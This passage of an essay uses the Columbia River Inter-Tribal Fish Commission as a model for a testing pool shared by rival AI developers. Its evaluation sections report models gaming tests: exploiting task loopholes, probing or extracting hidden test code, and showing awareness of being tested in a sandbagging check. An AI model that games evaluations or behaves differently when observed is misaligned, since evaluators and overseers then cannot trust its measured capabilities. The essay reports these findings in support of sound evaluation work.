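# Inter-Tribal Fish Commissions as a Model for Shared AI Testing Among Rival Developers

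## Treaty fishing on the Columbia River and the testing of AI models

The Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission (CRITFC) is a joint agency of four Native American tribes in the Pacific Northwest: the Nez Perce, Umatilla, Warm Springs and Yakama. The tribes founded it in 1977 to share the biologists, lawyers and other specialists they needed to manage their salmon fisheries and defend their fishing rights. Each tribe kept its own government and its authority over its fishery.

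Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a need that looks roughly similar to the tribes'. Each wants to know what a new model can do before releasing it, but the people and equipment for testing are scarce, and the developers compete fiercely. One possible answer is a testing body that they govern together. The Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission is a working example of this kind of arrangement, and has run a shared technical staff for separate tribes for nearly fifty years. No published work seems to make this comparison. The facts about each side come from treaties, court opinions and the organisations' own documents, while the lessons for AI are inferences.

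### The 1855 treaties

In June 1855 the United States signed a separate treaty with each of the four tribes. The tribes gave up most of their land but kept much smaller reservations and the right to fish. Article 3 of the Yakama treaty, which Washington State's Governor's Office of Indian Affairs publishes as *Treaty with the Yakama, 1855*, secures an exclusive right to fish in the streams that cross or border the reservation. It also secures a right to fish beyond the reservation at "all usual and accustomed places," "in common with" the territory's citizens. The other three treaties have nearly the same clause, and most of the later litigation was about what it means.

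Many of the usual places lay outside the reservations. The best known was Celilo Falls, where rapids crowded the salmon together and thousands of people gathered each spring to fish and trade. The official records of the treaty councils show that tribal leaders held off signing until the American negotiators assured them about such places. Isaac Stevens, the territorial governor, told a reluctant Nez Perce chief that Looking Glass, a leader of the tribe, could "catch fish at any of the fishing stations."

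The tribes had fished the river for thousands of years before the United States existed, and in the treaties they gave up land but kept their existing right to fish. Lawyers call this a reserved right. The Supreme Court took this view in 1905, in *United States v. Winans*. According to CRITFC's *Fisheries Timeline*, the justices held that treaty fishers could cross other people's land to reach their fishing places, and that courts should read the treaties as the tribes had understood them. Other tribes in the basin also have ties to the salmon, but CRITFC's *The Tribes' Treaty Reserved Fishing Rights* notes that only these four reserved a right to sea-run fish by treaty.

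The treaties rest on sovereignty, a people's authority to govern itself by making rules, enforcing them and dealing with other governments. Tribal sovereignty is inherent, meaning that it comes from the tribe itself rather than from a federal or state grant. The tribes still raise this point first in their dealings with other governments. When the Columbia River Treaty Tribes (2026) testified in April to the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which draws up ocean fishing rules for the West Coast, their speaker began by recalling that the four tribes had signed the treaties "as sovereign nations."

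### From a fair share to half the fish

By the 1960s the reserved right had shrunk badly in practice. The Dalles Dam had flooded Celilo Falls in 1957. The tribes were also at a disadvantage because salmon swim upstream from the sea, so whoever fishes lowest on the river gets the first chance at them. The commercial and sport fleets worked mainly in the ocean and below Bonneville Dam, the lowest dam on the Columbia, while the tribes' fishing places were mostly above it. *The Belloni Decision and Its Legacy*, by the legal scholars Blumm and Baermann, describes how the state counted the fish when they reached the dam, after the downstream fleets had taken theirs, and then imposed its conservation limits on the remaining fishing, which was the tribes'.

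In 1968 fourteen Yakama members sued Oregon's fishery officials. The federal government also sued the state, and all four tribes joined in. The court heard the two suits together, and lawyers now call the long-running case *U.S. v. Oregon*. Oregon argued that the treaties gave tribal members the same rights as any other citizen, so the state could close a stretch of river to them whenever it closed it to everyone else. In *Sohappy v. Smith*, Judge Robert Belloni (1969) answered that accepting this reading would mean ignoring "all history, anthropology, biology, prior case law" and the intentions of the people who signed the treaties.

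He ruled that the treaty tribes had a right to a fair share of the river's fish. The state could restrict their fishing only as much as the runs needed to survive, and it had to give the tribes notice and a meaningful part in making the rules. Oregon could still regulate treaty fishing without tribal consent. He kept the case open, expecting the parties to need to come back, and they did.

Belloni had not specified how large a fair share was. In 1974 Judge George Boldt ruled in *U.S. v. Washington*, a parallel case centred on the tribes of western Washington, that the tribes could take up to half of the harvestable fish that would otherwise pass their usual fishing places. Belloni promptly applied the same rule on the Columbia. Washington's officials and non-tribal fishers strongly resisted, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court, which largely upheld Boldt in 1979. Justice John Paul Stevens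 (1979), in *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association*, treated an equal split as the starting point and allowed courts to reduce the tribal half if a smaller catch would meet the tribes' needs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. V. Washington* summarises the ceiling as whatever gives the tribes "a moderate living." Stevens also ruled, contrary to Boldt, that fish the tribes caught on their own reservations or took for ceremonies and subsistence counted toward the tribal half.

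Fishery managers calculate the "harvestable" surplus by estimating the run size, which is the number of fish of one stock returning to the river that season, and subtracting the escapement goal, which is the number that must get past the nets so that enough survive to spawn. In a hypothetical season with an estimated run of 100,000 and an escapement goal of 60,000, the surplus is 40,000 and the treaty share is at most 20,000. If the true run turns out to be 90,000, the surplus drops to 30,000 and the treaty share to 15,000. A 10% error in the estimate therefore changes the tribes' share by 25%, so a right to half the fish is worth much less to a tribe that cannot check the count.

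### Why the tribes built a commission

The victories also left the tribes with fishing regulations to write and enforce. In 1974 a federal appeals court held in *Settler v. Lameer* that the fishing right belonged to the tribe, not the individual fisher, and that the tribes had kept the authority to regulate their members' fishing on and off the reservations. The next year Congress passed the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act, which let tribes take over functions that federal agencies had performed for them.

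The states were still managing the river one run at a time. Blumm and Baermann write that the tribes kept having to ask for emergency injunctions, often leaving the court only a few days to weigh the arguments. In 1975 Belloni, tired of this, ordered the tribes and states to work out a comprehensive plan, and it took them until February 1977 to reach a five-year agreement. The agreement was an early form of co-management, in which tribal, state and federal governments manage a fishery jointly, each with its own legal authority. That authority distinguishes co-management from consultation, where a party gives its opinion and somebody else decides.

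The plan did badly because it left ocean fishing uncontrolled and did nothing specific to replace the runs that development had destroyed. But to take part in it, or in any successor, the tribes needed people who could argue about fish with the state agencies' biologists. According to CRITFC's own account of its founding, the rulings and the new law greatly increased the demands on tribal management, and the tribes did not have the resources to meet them. The tribes were still small decades later, when the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development's *Honoring Nations* (2002) put their combined population at about twenty thousand. It would have been a strange use of scarce money, even where it was possible, for each tribe to hire its own full set of salmon biologists, hydrologists and lawyers to study the same river. In March 1977, a month after the court approved the plan, the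 four tribes created the commission by resolution.

The Harvard Project presents the commission primarily as a response to the failure of the federal and state governments to protect the salmon. The Oregon Encyclopedia adds an earlier origin, the Celilo Fish Committee, through which tribes had managed fishing around the falls before the dam. By these accounts, the commission gave the tribes a united front towards outsiders as well as a shared technical staff. The two purposes supported each other, since good data strengthens a tribe's case in court or at a hearing. The shared staff is the more obvious part for AI developers to copy, so the analogy is only partial.

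The commission today consists of the fish and wildlife committees of the four tribes. Each tribe decides the size of its committee and how to choose its members. CRITFC's roster for 2025–26 had fourteen commissioners from the Nez Perce and four from the Umatilla, but each tribe has one vote and the commission acts only when all four agree. Commissioners meet at least monthly, and often more frequently by telephone during the fishing seasons. The chair rotates among the tribes each year. Ryan Smith Sr. of Warm Springs took over from Ashton Picard of the Nez Perce at the July 2026 meeting (CRITFC, 2026).

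The commissioners oversee a professional staff, which numbered more than seventy in 2002. CRITFC's *Who We Are* lists biologists, hydrologists, legal experts, enforcement officers and public information specialists. They do research, help shape policy and support the tribes in litigation, and they have developed an automated system for counting and analysing fish. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the regional planning body for power and wildlife, the commission also polices tribal fishing and plans the salmon fisheries between Bonneville and McNary dams, where only the tribes fish. The four tribes still run their own fisheries programmes, and the commission's specialists help when a tribe asks.

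### What it takes to test a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Some are little more than exams. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, describes a quick method in which the developer runs a new model on standard question sets. If the model consistently scores below an older one that the developer judged safe, the developer infers that it poses no greater risk. If that comparison isn't reassuring, testers look at particular bottlenecks. For example, if experts think most novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill, testers check whether the model can supply that skill. In the most demanding method, novices attempt a simulation of a large part of an attack from start to finish, with and without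 the model, and testers measure the difference. Tests with human participants take longer than automated ones, which often give an incomplete picture, but they provide better evidence about the real world.

Doing any of this well takes more than a login. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is a developer's own view of what outside testers need, so it is hardly a neutral source on how much access is enough. Its examples are useful all the same, because they show how far a result can shift with the conditions of the test:

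- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget on a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still climbing at the top of the range.
- METR, an independent group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, at first got a figure of roughly 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks. Without those successes the estimate was about 6 hours.
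- Apollo Research, another independent tester, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. It answered correctly anyway. But in 52% of those samples its reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate steps, showed signs of awareness that this was a test. In the comparison samples the figure was zero.

A tester with a small budget would have underrated the models in the first case. One without skilled reviewers would have overrated GPT-5.4 by a factor of two, and one who saw only GPT-5.5's final answers would have missed the complication. Testers also need to know how best to set up the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retries that let a model carry out a long task. They can build some of this themselves, but they depend on the developer for reasoning traces, details of the safeguards and access to an unreleased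 model.

Developers test their own models, and the Forum's report advises them to keep the people who assess a model apart from those who build it. Independent groups such as METR and Apollo also test some models, on terms that each developer sets. OpenAI has given both groups access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. The remaining testers are government institutes, of which the British one is the most prominent in OpenAI's account. None of this testing rests on a court ruling like Judge Belloni's. Much of the developers' testing follows from safety frameworks that they wrote for themselves. These frameworks name the capabilities that the developers would consider intolerable without safeguards and explain how they will look for them.

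### A pool that rivals would govern

The proposal would create a jointly controlled body, here called the pool, to hold evaluation capacity: the expert staff, test sets, computing power, secure facilities and model access that evaluations need. Rival developers would choose its governing board, much as the four tribes send their committees to the commission, and the pool's staff would test the members' models. Each developer would still train its own models and decide when to release them, as each tribe still runs its own fishery.

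METR, Apollo and the British institute do not fit this description because, although they may work with several developers, the developers do not govern them. The Frontier Model Forum is the likeliest candidate for an existing pool, and its structure comes fairly close. According to its *Our mission* page, it is a non-profit established in 2023, with an operating board of representatives from its member firms, and is funded by their fees. Its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in mid-2025. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. This boundary is looser than the commission's because the treaties of 1855 settled which tribes hold the river's reserved rights, while the list of companies at the frontier changes.

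The Frontier Model Forum differs in what its members share. Its mandates are to identify good practice and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes workstreams on biological risk, cyber risk, security, and safety frameworks. In March 2025 the members also signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page calls the agreement the first of its kind. This is real cooperation between rivals, and it provides some of what a pool would need.

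The Forum helps its members share knowledge about testing but still leaves the testing to each company. The commission's staff count fish and analyse the runs, whereas the Forum's published mandates don't include a shared team that evaluates members' unreleased models and reports the results. Some less public arrangement between developers may come closer. Under the Forum's information-sharing agreement, a developer can learn from a rival that a certain attack gets past a model's safeguards. To find out whether the attack works on its own next model, it has to run the test itself or find an outside evaluator.

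## What is shared: salmon, expert staff and testing capacity

Whether competing developers could sensibly run such tests together depends partly on what they would be sharing. Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holders can keep outsiders from using it. A common-pool resource, such as a groundwater basin with many wells, is rival but hard to close to outsiders. A club good, such as a subscription database, is excludable but not rival. A public good, such as a broadcast flood warning, is neither. Private goods, which include most things people buy in shops, are both. Many real cases fall between these categories.

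The salmon are a common-pool resource. A fish caught by one tribe is no longer available to the others, and no tribe can fence off the run, because it passes one fishing place after another on its way upstream. The rulings on the treaty share don't divide it between the tribes. The legal scholar Berger, in *Intertribal* (2024), counts the Columbia among the places where several tribes hold fishing rights with no division between them, so they have to work out who catches what. They also have to maintain the stock. *Pacific Salmon Fisheries Management*, a book chapter on the many bodies that govern the fish, treats dividing a catch and maintaining a stock as separate problems, which different institutions often handle.

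The four tribes have to share the salmon, but they chose to share biologists, lawyers and laboratories, and any of them could in principle leave and hire its own hydrologist. Money was a large part of the reason they pooled these resources. Berger notes that of the hundreds of federally recognised tribes, only fourteen have a resident population above 10,000. Each year the federal government gives the states hundreds of millions of dollars from taxes on hunting and fishing gear, and gives the tribes none of it. A separate grant programme for tribal wildlife work provides about $9,000 per tribe per year, too little to employ a biologist for long.

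A biologist's working day is a private good, since a day spent on one tribe's stream can't be spent on another's. But much of what the biologist produces, such as a forecast of the spring run, is as useful to four tribes as to one. The commission is therefore roughly a club that pays for scarce staff and equipment to produce knowledge that all its members can use.

Evaluation capacity looks much more like the staff than the salmon. An evaluator who spends three weeks on one developer's model can't spend them on another's, and a secure room or a block of computing power is limited in the same way. But four developers can use a good test harness, or a reliable way of spotting when a model has exploited a loophole, as well as one can. Nobody has a right to a share of the world's evaluators. This should make a pool easier to set up, because the members needn't first settle who owns what, but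 also easier to leave. A tribe that left the commission would still have to agree with its neighbours about the catch, whereas a developer that left a pool could go back to hiring its own testers. The pool would therefore have to remain more useful to its members than working alone.

If developers share anything the way the tribes share a salmon run, it is probably their reputation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that an incident at one weak company can reflect badly on the whole industry. No developer can opt out of that, and each one's carelessness makes the public less patient with all of them. Every developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals' models tested, even though the testers themselves are not a common-pool resource.

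### A test that wears out

A secret test set is harder to classify. Testers keep the questions secret because a model trained on the answers can score well without being more capable. Two developers can use the same questions at the same time without interfering with each other, so on any one day the set looks like a club good. Over a year or two it looks less like one, because each use exposes the questions a little.

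Some of the exposure of test questions comes through training data. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), a theoretical paper on benchmarks, describes how web crawlers pick up questions posted online and how developers collect training data from calls to their closed models. The calls are the harder problem for a pool, since testing a closed model normally means sending it the questions.

Scores leak information too. Suppose a developer can submit answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions and see its exact total. If it changes one answer and resubmits, the new total shows whether the change was right, so after about a hundred rounds it has the whole answer key. A developer that can't see the questions learns more slowly, but it can still keep whichever changes to its model raise the score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses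 how to run machine-learning contests, gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk that entrants were fitting their systems to those tasks.

According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), even developers acting in good faith will tend to adopt the techniques that do well on a popular test, and over time this spoils the test much as a leak would. Models can also search for the answers. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about one task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

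Exposing test questions can do considerable damage. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 13% on the new problems. Because the original set was public, the experiment shows how much damage exposure can eventually do, but not how quickly it would affect a private set.

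Within a pool, then, a secret test set is rather like a common-pool resource. A developer that runs it one more time gets the full benefit of the extra result, but the test becomes slightly less useful to every member. Fisheries protect the breeding stock with an escapement goal. A pool could do something similar by capping each member's runs and holding some questions back, as *Measuring what Matters* recommends for benchmarks in general. It could also report a rough score range instead of an exact score, which would slow the guessing described above.

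A depleted salmon run can recover if people leave it alone for long enough, but *M-GATE* (2026), a paper that introduces a translation benchmark, notes that a test's contamination cannot be undone and that the risk grows as the test ages. Somebody therefore has to keep writing new questions. *LLM Olympiad* carries this further with a sealed exam. Developers freeze their models before anyone can see the tasks, a central body runs every model in the same harness, and the organisers then publish everything. This prevents most leaks, but it uses up a whole test each time. It also suits a fixed exam date better than it suits developers who release models when they are ready.

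New tests can be expensive, which strengthens the case for sharing them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. He would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A test with twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. Four developers could each pay for their own test, or they could buy one together and ration its use.

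### What pooling has delivered on the Columbia

According to the 2002 case study by the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development, the commission's staff devised a method for estimating how many young salmon are eaten by birds, and a screening process for judging how land use affects habitat. They also built StreamNet, an information system for tribal, state and federal fisheries programmes, and supported the tribal projects that brought salmon back to the Umatilla and Clearwater rivers, where some species had died out.

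A programme to market the tribes' fish raised fishers' total revenue from $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, according to the case study, and benefited more than four hundred fishers. Each gained about $2,500 a year on average, which is useful but not transformative. The case study also credits the programme with a tenfold increase in fish prices. Revenue only tripled, so if both figures cover the same fish, the fishers must have sold 70% less of it. Perhaps the price rise applied to only some of the sales, but the case study doesn't explain.

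A CRITFC chronology dates the marketing programme to 1991 and records large runs of spring chinook, summer steelhead and coho in 2001, the year before the award. More fish would have raised revenue without any marketing, although they would make the tenfold price increase even harder to account for. Selling fish is also very different from testing AI models.

The commission's genetics laboratory at Hagerman, Idaho, is a closer match to shared AI testing. CRITFC's *Hagerman Genetics Laboratory* traces the lab to a 1999 agreement with the University of Idaho, which helped pay for it. The current building, which opened in 2006, has six analytical laboratories and an archive of tissue samples from around the Pacific Northwest. One of its machines can process nearly 800 genetic samples at a time. Work at Hagerman has led to more than forty peer-reviewed papers since 2002.

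The laboratory's main service to managers is identifying where a fish came from. Salmon from healthy and struggling stocks can swim up the river together, and they may look the same in a net. For hatchery fish, the laboratory uses parentage-based tagging. Staff take tissue samples from the adults when a hatchery spawns them and record their genetic profiles. Years later, anyone who samples one of the offspring can match it to its parents, which reveals its hatchery and age. For wild fish, geneticists compare a sample with the profiles of known stocks. *Monitoring Salmonid Hatchery Stocks with Parentage Based Tagging Technology* (Hess, Hasselman and colleagues, 2016) lists the uses of parentage-based tagging so far, including estimating how many fish of each stock pass a dam and when, and identifying which stocks a fishery is catching.

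Tagging coverage is good but uneven. *Utility of Parentage Based Tagging for Research, Monitoring, and Evaluation* (Lewis, Horn and colleagues, 2026) reports an average expected tagging rate of about 90% across 52 collections of Chinook salmon, with a low of 57%, and an average of about 95% across 15 collections of steelhead. Some rates are low partly because some hatcheries also breed from wild fish, whose parents are not in the records.

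The tribes' spending on genetics also helps the state of Idaho, which manages its own anglers on some of the same runs. The state's Eagle Fish Genetics Lab works with the commission's project so that everyone in the basin uses the same genetic markers. By sampling the parents, the lab in effect marks about 12 million young fish of each species every year. The tribes seem to accept that the state benefits, probably because data is more useful in a negotiation when the other side also trusts it. An AI pool would face the same choice whenever it developed a better testing method, since publishing the method would help companies that had paid nothing towards it.

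This evidence for pooling has limits. The Harvard Project wrote its case study to explain why the commission had won an award, so it was studying a case already chosen for its success. The favourable description of the laboratory comes from the commission itself. There is also no similar river where four tribes with the same rights each hired their own scientists to compare against. Berger studied three other inter-tribal organisations and thinks they improved wildlife management, but concedes that there are too many variables to measure their ecological effect rigorously. Still, it seems fairly safe to infer that none of the four tribes would have built a laboratory like Hagerman's alone. CBFish, a database of fish projects in the basin, lists the commission's work on identifying stocks as running from 2008 to 2032, which would be hard for a small government to sustain by itself.

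### Short of time, computing power and access

Developers have far more money than the tribes, so they would need a reason other than limited funds to pool their testing. The most likely reason is that good testing is scarce, even for those who can pay for it.

Outside testers often get very little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got one week. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, so they often find only the obvious problems. Testing periods seem to be getting shorter. In July 2026 some testers told Axios they had days to study a model,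 down from weeks.

Testers also have limited access to the models. They often have to share one connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they can finish a thorough evaluation. Charnock and colleagues add that many get only black-box access, so they can question the model and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings or retrain it to check for hidden behavior.

Meanwhile, *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking the most advanced models is rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a single puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, cost $26,000 at its most efficient reasoning setting. That would be a negligible expense for a large developer but a significant one for a small non-profit.

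Models are also becoming too capable for the existing tests. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts at cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, which is far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. METR didn't regard either number as a sound measurement. A better estimate would require longer tasks and more people to check for cheating.

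Brundage and colleagues describe a shortage of talent for auditing AI companies, which requires experts in fields as different as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Where one organisation lacks that range of expertise, they suggest that several form a consortium. Developers already use some of the same testers. METR worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and published reports on GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 about five weeks apart in early 2025, according to the list of evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

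Demand for outside evaluators is growing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies are expanding their work with them. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo, to work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of an earlier pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees.

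A pool could ease some of these shortages by hiring rare specialists and paying for new tests once instead of four times. It couldn't by itself lengthen a one-week testing window, because each developer decides how long to wait before a release, and outside testers who depend on developers' goodwill are in a poor position to demand more time. Developers might give more time and access to a body they govern, but that is a guess. Most of this evidence comes from outside testers. Developers' in-house teams already have the model and the computing power, and it is less clear from published sources whether they are short-staffed enough to want a pool.

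### How large a pool would have to be

Pooling saves staff when members need them at different times. In an invented example, four developers each release four models a year, and each release needs six evaluators for three weeks. If each developer keeps its own team, they employ 24 evaluators in total. Each team spends 12 weeks a year testing releases and the other 40 on other work.

A pool of 12 evaluators could test two releases at once, so it would fall short only when three or four developers were testing at the same time. At a random moment, the chance that a given developer is testing is 12/52, or about 0.231. If the release dates are independent of each other, the chance that exactly three are testing is 4 × 0.231³ × 0.769, or about 3.8%, and the chance that all four are testing is 0.231⁴, or about 0.3%. The pool would therefore be short of staff about 4% of the time, or roughly two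 weeks a year, with half the people needed to test all four developers' releases at once.

This slightly understates the problem, because developers would notice the shortage only when they had something to test. While one developer is testing a release, there is about a 14% chance at any moment that at least two of the other three are testing too.

The assumption of independent dates is much more doubtful. A developer has good reason to answer a rival's release quickly with its own. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an April 2026 issue of the weekly newsletter Transformer, covered both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4. One such week proves little, but weeks like it would strain a shared pool. To see how much bunching matters, suppose all four developers test within the same six weeks each quarter, and each is equally likely to use the first three weeks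 or the last three. In the worst case, all four test in exactly the same weeks every time.

| Evaluators in the pool | Time short of staff per year, independent dates | Same six weeks each quarter | All four at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | about 2 weeks (4%) | 7.5 weeks (14%) | 12 weeks (23%) |
| 18 | about 1 day (0.3%) | 1.5 weeks (3%) | 12 weeks (23%) |
| 24 | none | none | none |

With moderate bunching, a pool of 12 would be too small for half the time that any given developer was testing, and the members would probably not tolerate that for long. A pool of 18 would work reasonably well but would save only six people. If all the developers always released at the same time, pooling would save no evaluators, though the members could still share tests and methods.

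The example also assumes that developers need testing only briefly before each release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. Apollo wants evaluators to work within each developer throughout. If each of the four developers needed six evaluators all year, they would need 24 in total, and staggering the dates would no longer reduce that number. Pooling would then make most sense for specialists whom each developer needs only occasionally, such as experts in biological weapons, and for expensive facilities and tests.

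### Who goes first when releases collide

Any pool smaller than peak demand needs a rule for busy weeks. Suppose three developers each bring a model to the 12-person pool on the same day and plan to release in three weeks. A full test takes six people three weeks, or 18 person-weeks, so the three models need 54 person-weeks, but the pool can supply only 36 before the release date.

Under a queue, the pool would fully test the two models booked first. The remaining developer would have to wait three weeks or release without the pool's results. A queue is easy to understand and hard to manipulate at the last minute, but it encourages developers to book slots they may not need. It also doesn't rank models by danger, so a minor update could get a full test while a much more capable model waited behind it.

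Equal shares would give each model 12 person-weeks, or two-thirds of a full test. This rule is the easiest to defend among equals, and rivals might agree to it most readily. But a rushed test tends to miss the less obvious problems, so the pool could produce three unreliable results. If the developers were willing to wait, four people could finish each test in four and a half weeks, assuming the work divides neatly. Often it won't, because a pool may have only one virologist, who can't be expected to do work of the same quality when split among three models.

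Testing the riskiest model first focuses effort where a missed danger would do the most harm, which is presumably the point of having a pool. But someone has to judge the risk before the test that is supposed to measure it. Rough indicators would help. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of evaluators' access to the kind of release, with the least access for minor updates and the most for a step-change in capabilities, and a pool could rank its queue in the same way. The pool's staff should do the ranking, perhaps after a day or two of standard question sets, because a developer in a hurry might exaggerate its model's dangers to get an early slot, while another might play them down to avoid bad publicity.

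A strict risk ranking would also tend to put the same members last. A developer whose models trail the frontier would pay its dues but rarely get a timely test in a busy season, and it could leave. A mixed rule might keep the group together by assigning six evaluators to the riskiest model and three to each of the others. The riskiest would get its full 18 person-weeks and the others 9 each, enough for a basic check before release and a head start on the full test afterwards.

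## Delegated authority: what members hand over, keep and can take back

A pool could apply a rule about busy weeks only if its members had given it the authority to do so. The four tribes have given their commission less authority than outsiders tend to assume, and one tribe once took some back.

A member delegates a stated power when it lets a common body use that power on its behalf and can later take it back. A landlord who authorises an agent to sign leases has delegated a power, and any lease the agent signs within the agreed limits binds her as if she had signed it herself. If she sells the building instead, she has transferred the power and can't recover it by changing her mind. If she only asks the agent what rent to charge, she has taken advice, which has no effect until she acts on it.

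### Who sets the fishing season

Only the tribes can set fishing seasons, as CRITFC explains in a list of common misunderstandings. So although people sometimes describe the commission as holding co-management authority that the tribes have delegated to it, it doesn't decide when tribal members may fish. Staff from the commission and the tribes give the commissioners the latest catch figures and run sizes and an analysis of the options. The commissioners recommend a season, and each tribe then makes regulations for its own members. The tribes try to adopt the same season, which is fairer to fishers and easier to police, but any of them can choose a different one.

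A Yakama notice from January 2014 illustrates the last step. *2014 Commercial Winter Fishing Season* (Lewis, George et al., 2014), written for the tribe's fish and wildlife committee, opened the Columbia to commercial gillnets. It cited the Yakama law code as the source of both the regulations and the power to enforce them. Since the commission consists of the tribes' fish and wildlife committees, the same people can recommend a season as commissioners and then enact it as tribal officials.

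Chairman Watson Totus signed the commission's constitution for the Yakama in 1977, according to CRITFC. The preamble states a common purpose, which the Harvard Project quotes: "by unity of action we can best accomplish these things." Acting together doesn't require the tribes to give up any power to regulate. CRITFC maintains that each tribe "retains all of its treaty rights and management authorities." CRITFC wrote this to reassure tribal members who suspected otherwise, so it had a reason to play down its own power, but the Yakama notice is consistent with the claim.

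The commission advises and coordinates on fishing seasons. It has somewhat more authority when it speaks for the tribes. *Testimony of Chair Jeremy Takala* (2025) requests specific sums from a congressional subcommittee on behalf of all four tribes, including $6.4 million for fisheries management. The clearest case of delegation is the commission's police force, whose officers can arrest people under tribal law.

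### Putting the limits in writing

Another inter-tribal body, on the Kuskokwim River in Alaska, has a constitution that sets out the limits of delegation in detail. The Kuskokwim River Inter-Tribal Fisheries Commission adopted it on an interim basis in August 2017. It gives the body broad purposes, including co-management plans that divide up the catch, but only four powers:

- to advocate and coordinate the commission's positions;
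- to adopt plans, policies, procedures and resolutions;
- to seek, accept and spend funding;
- to consider tribally affiliated organisations for non-voting membership.

The body has no other authority unless the members delegate it by resolution. A tribe passes one resolution to join and another to authorise its commissioner to vote, and it can leave at any time by passing a third. Everything the body does in a tribe's name therefore depends on a decision that the tribe's own government made and can reverse. *Constitution Yukon River Inter Tribal Fish Commission* (2022) contains nearly the same limit on delegated powers.

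The Kuskokwim body's purposes go further than its powers. It can adopt a plan for sharing the catch, but none of its listed powers lets it punish a fisher who ignores the plan, so it depends on the tribes to carry the plan out. A pool could easily end up in the same position if its founders gave it the purpose of preventing unsafe releases but no power to do anything about one.

The amendment rule may be a weak point. Two-thirds of the Kuskokwim commissioners can amend the constitution, so the commission could gain a power that a member tribe opposed. The tribes must get at least 90 days' notice of an amendment vote, which gives a tribe that objects time to leave. Developers would probably want stronger protection, such as a rule that a new power applies only to members that accept it.

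Inter-tribal bodies can also choose their legal form, and Berger compares three:

- **A non-profit under state law.** Guidance is plentiful and many private grants are open only to such organisations. But they face restrictions on lobbying, and may find it harder to claim the tribes' immunity from lawsuits.
- **A federal charter under the Indian Reorganization Act.** This makes the link to the tribes clear and may help with federal funding, but the tribes must petition the Secretary of the Interior, which can be slow.
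- **Inter-tribal law.** The tribes write a constitution together and each joins through its own procedures. Berger considers this the most flexible option, although it has no standard template and courts have decided few cases about it.

The Northwest Indian Fisheries Commission, which serves twenty tribes in western Washington, took the inter-tribal route and later created a separate charity to receive tax-deductible donations. CRITFC seems to have taken the same route, judging by its founding resolutions and constitution, but it handled donations differently. According to the Harvard Project, the fund it set up in 2000 counts for tax purposes as a subdivision of tribal government, so donors can deduct their gifts while the fund sets its own disclosure standards. By 2002 the commission had attracted at least sixty new donors, who gave more than $1.5 million.

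Developers can't make law, so they would have to build a pool out of ordinary company law and contracts. A tribe can tell its commissioners how to vote, but under American law the directors of a non-profit generally owe their loyalty to the non-profit, even if a member appointed them. A developer that gave such a board control of all its delegated powers might find its own appointee obliged to vote against it. It would be safer to set out the powers in a separate contract between each developer and the pool. Each developer could then see exactly what it had handed over, and could end the contract on agreed terms without breaking up the organisation.

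### The Celilo Fish Committee

The tribes had previously belonged to a common body with a much weaker basis. In the early twentieth century, dams on other rivers drove many Native fishers to Celilo Falls. Particular families held the fishing sites there, and an official called the Salmon Chief regulated the fishery by custom. Fisher's *Celilo Fish Committee* recounts that many newcomers ignored him and that factions began to fight over the best sites. The Office of Indian Affairs, the federal agency responsible for the tribes, got tired of the disputes and called for an inter-tribal committee to settle them.

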